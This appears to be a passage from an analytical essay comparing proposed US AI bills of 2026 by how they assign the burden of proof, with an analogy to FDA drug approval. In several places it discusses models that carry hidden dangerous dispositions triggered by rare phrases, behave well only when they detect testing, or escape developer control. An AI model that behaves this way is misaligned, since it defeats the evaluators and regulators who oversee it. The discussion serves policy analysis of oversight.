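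q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

which here is about 1.1%. If the government can block the model only by showing that it is more likely than not dangerous, the company can release it. If the company must first show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, it cannot. Under these two rules, the burden of proof decides the outcome for every model whose probability of being dangerous lies between 0.1% and 50%.

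### What each proposal requires

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated a fourth text, which no member has introduced.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. OpenAI advocated a similar idea, licences for powerful models, a few years ago, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the think tank CSIS.

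Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency could do so.

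The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. That omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge who reached this stage would already have found an imminent risk of catastrophe.

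A reasonable argument for Anthropic's approach is that officials who can withhold approval can use that power against companies they dislike, as the English Crown did with printers. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly because the executive branch had already targeted the company. An independent judge offers some protection against such abuse, but would also protect a company whose model was dangerous in a way that nobody could yet demonstrate.

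Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the original cosponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills and say it has no binding federal safety standards.

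The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) contains two tests. Licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers at least every six months, judging whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would have to give the facts and reasons in writing. The order would not need a court's permission and would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

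The first test resembles the comparison of expected benefit and expected harm used throughout this subject. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, b is the benefit if it is safe and H is the harm if it is dangerous, the model passes when (1 − p)b > pH. With b = 10 and H = 1,000, p has to be below about 0.99%, so the model with a 1.1% chance of being dangerous narrowly fails. A verifier who reached that conclusion would report it and recommend changes. But the bill fines companies for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its findings, not for releasing a model that the verifier thinks inadequate. The regulator could require some corrections by rule.

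The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, divides the burden of proof. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, Maloy says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

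| Proposal | Who decides | What the decision requires | If the evidence is inconclusive | Status on 4 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Approval before release | The company has to wait | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | Compliance with government standards, and no sign of unacceptable danger | Depends on the standards | Discussion draft |
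| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The company can release | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk from the Commerce Department | The company can release | Not introduced; Anthropic is rewriting part of it |

None of these proposals is law. The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it. After the criticism, Anthropic said its draft's section on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Hashim, the company suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

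### One model under two of the bills

A hypothetical company has built a model that writes software. The model has passed every test, but the company admits that it cannot rule out a hidden dangerous disposition. The chance that the model is dangerous is 1.1%.

Under Anthropic's draft, the outside evaluators would have found nothing to report. The Commerce Department would have at least an arguable case that a 1.1% chance of mass death is a foreseeable risk, but it would struggle to show that the risk was imminent because it couldn't say what the model would do or when. The judge would almost certainly refuse the order, and being candid would not have harmed the company.

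Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to persuade the regulator, which might reject the application because of the company's admission. If the regulator required proof that the model had no hidden disposition, neither the company nor any competitor with a similar model could release it. If the regulator accepted clean test results, the model would go on sale as it would under Anthropic's draft, but later. Putting the burden of proof on the company therefore changes whether the model is released only if the standard of proof is fairly demanding.

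The July version of FRONTIER might give the government slightly more latitude than Anthropic's draft. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and the Secretary could argue that a 1.1% chance is already present. The company would then have to get the order set aside. But the Secretary would still need a factual basis for calling the risk material, and clean test results would not provide one.

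The burden of proof also affects what companies try to find out. If the government has to prove danger, a developer can avoid giving it evidence by not looking for hidden dispositions. Making the developer prove safety gives it a reason to pay for better tools, provided they could help it win approval. Shavell's point that developers generally know more about their products than officials do also favours giving developers the burden, though they may know very little more about hidden dispositions.

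### Why drug companies can produce the evidence

American drug law has tried both arrangements. Under a 1938 statute, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly telling its distributor that the application was incomplete. Congress changed the law in 1962, and a company now has to wait for the FDA's approval and show with substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials, that the drug works.

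Companies can meet that burden because a trial measures more or less what the regulator wants to know. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment and count the outcomes in each group. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 people taking it has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. The pills in the trial are chemically the same as the ones pharmacies will sell, and the drug does not act differently because it is being tested.

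An AI developer can run far more tests than a drug company can recruit patients. If a phrase that triggers a model's hidden bad behaviour occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, 30 million test conversations would have a 95% chance of including it, and a large company could afford to run them. But the test conversations would have to resemble real ones closely enough to contain the phrase at its natural rate. Someone would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is hard if it is a subtle flaw in a program. And a model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave well in every test.

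Drug trials also miss dangers. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after about five years on the market, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA weighs a drug's known benefits against its known risks and watches for other risks after approval, but it doesn't require proof that the drug has no hidden dangers. That is tolerable partly because a bad drug injures patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A model's disposition is the same in every copy and could appear in many of them at once, so a regulator who copied the FDA's standard would take a larger risk with less information.

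### When approval amounts to a ban

An approval requirement bans everything it covers if its standard is impossible to meet. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, as in the example above, and a regulator approves only those with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. An audit would then have to catch about 99.5% of dangerous models, and no audit of hidden dispositions has come close to that. Congress would have banned new advanced models without saying so or debating it, whereas the sponsors of the superintelligence bill openly call theirs a ban.

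A demanding standard can also discourage products that would have passed. After 1962, the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law was mostly responsible, while others have blamed a shortage of promising research. Some of the lost drugs presumably did not work.

The effect of an impossible standard of proof depends on who must meet it. It would stop every release if applied to developers, but the July FRONTIER text applies it to verifiers, where it would hardly restrain anyone. To license a verifier, the regulator must find that every element of the verifier's plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level of safety. Nobody can show that for hidden dispositions, so a regulator who read the words literally would license no verifiers. Developers' duty to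 hire one starts only after the first licence, so the largest developers would face only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

### When approval becomes a formality

A regulator under pressure to keep products moving is perhaps more likely to make the opposite mistake and accept weak proof, because an overworked examiner with a clean report and no obvious reason to refuse will usually approve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a plan to check models before release and concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to" the capacity of the responsible agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

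Private auditors could make this worse. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examine, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, defends a competitive market provided that verifiers are "accountable for real-world outcomes". FRONTIER's July text only partly meets that condition. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, but a hidden disposition might not appear until long after the verifier had been paid. People could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

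Using government evaluators, as the SAFE draft proposes, would remove the commercial pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five leading laboratories, so the government could perhaps do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry. But government evaluators would use the same tests, and their independence would not help them find a disposition that those tests miss.

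Weak approval could be worse than none if a developer could use it as a defence when sued, much as police officers can point to having given the Miranda warnings. The institute therefore wants companies to remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

### Asking for something a company can prove

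A regulator could base approval partly on facts that a developer can establish. The developer could produce records showing that graders never saw the chain of thought, or that the model's opaque serial depth is below a cap, even though it can't prove that the model has no hidden disposition. The developer could also start with a small group of customers and apply to expand, as drug companies start with small trials. These steps wouldn't prove the model safe, but they would give the regulator grounds to refuse some applications without refusing all of them.

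Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be prophylactic, because it would also cover some research that would do no harm. Inspectors could check compliance partly by asking who had approved each experiment.

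The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November. At that pace, several more generations would reach the public before any company had to meet the new standards.
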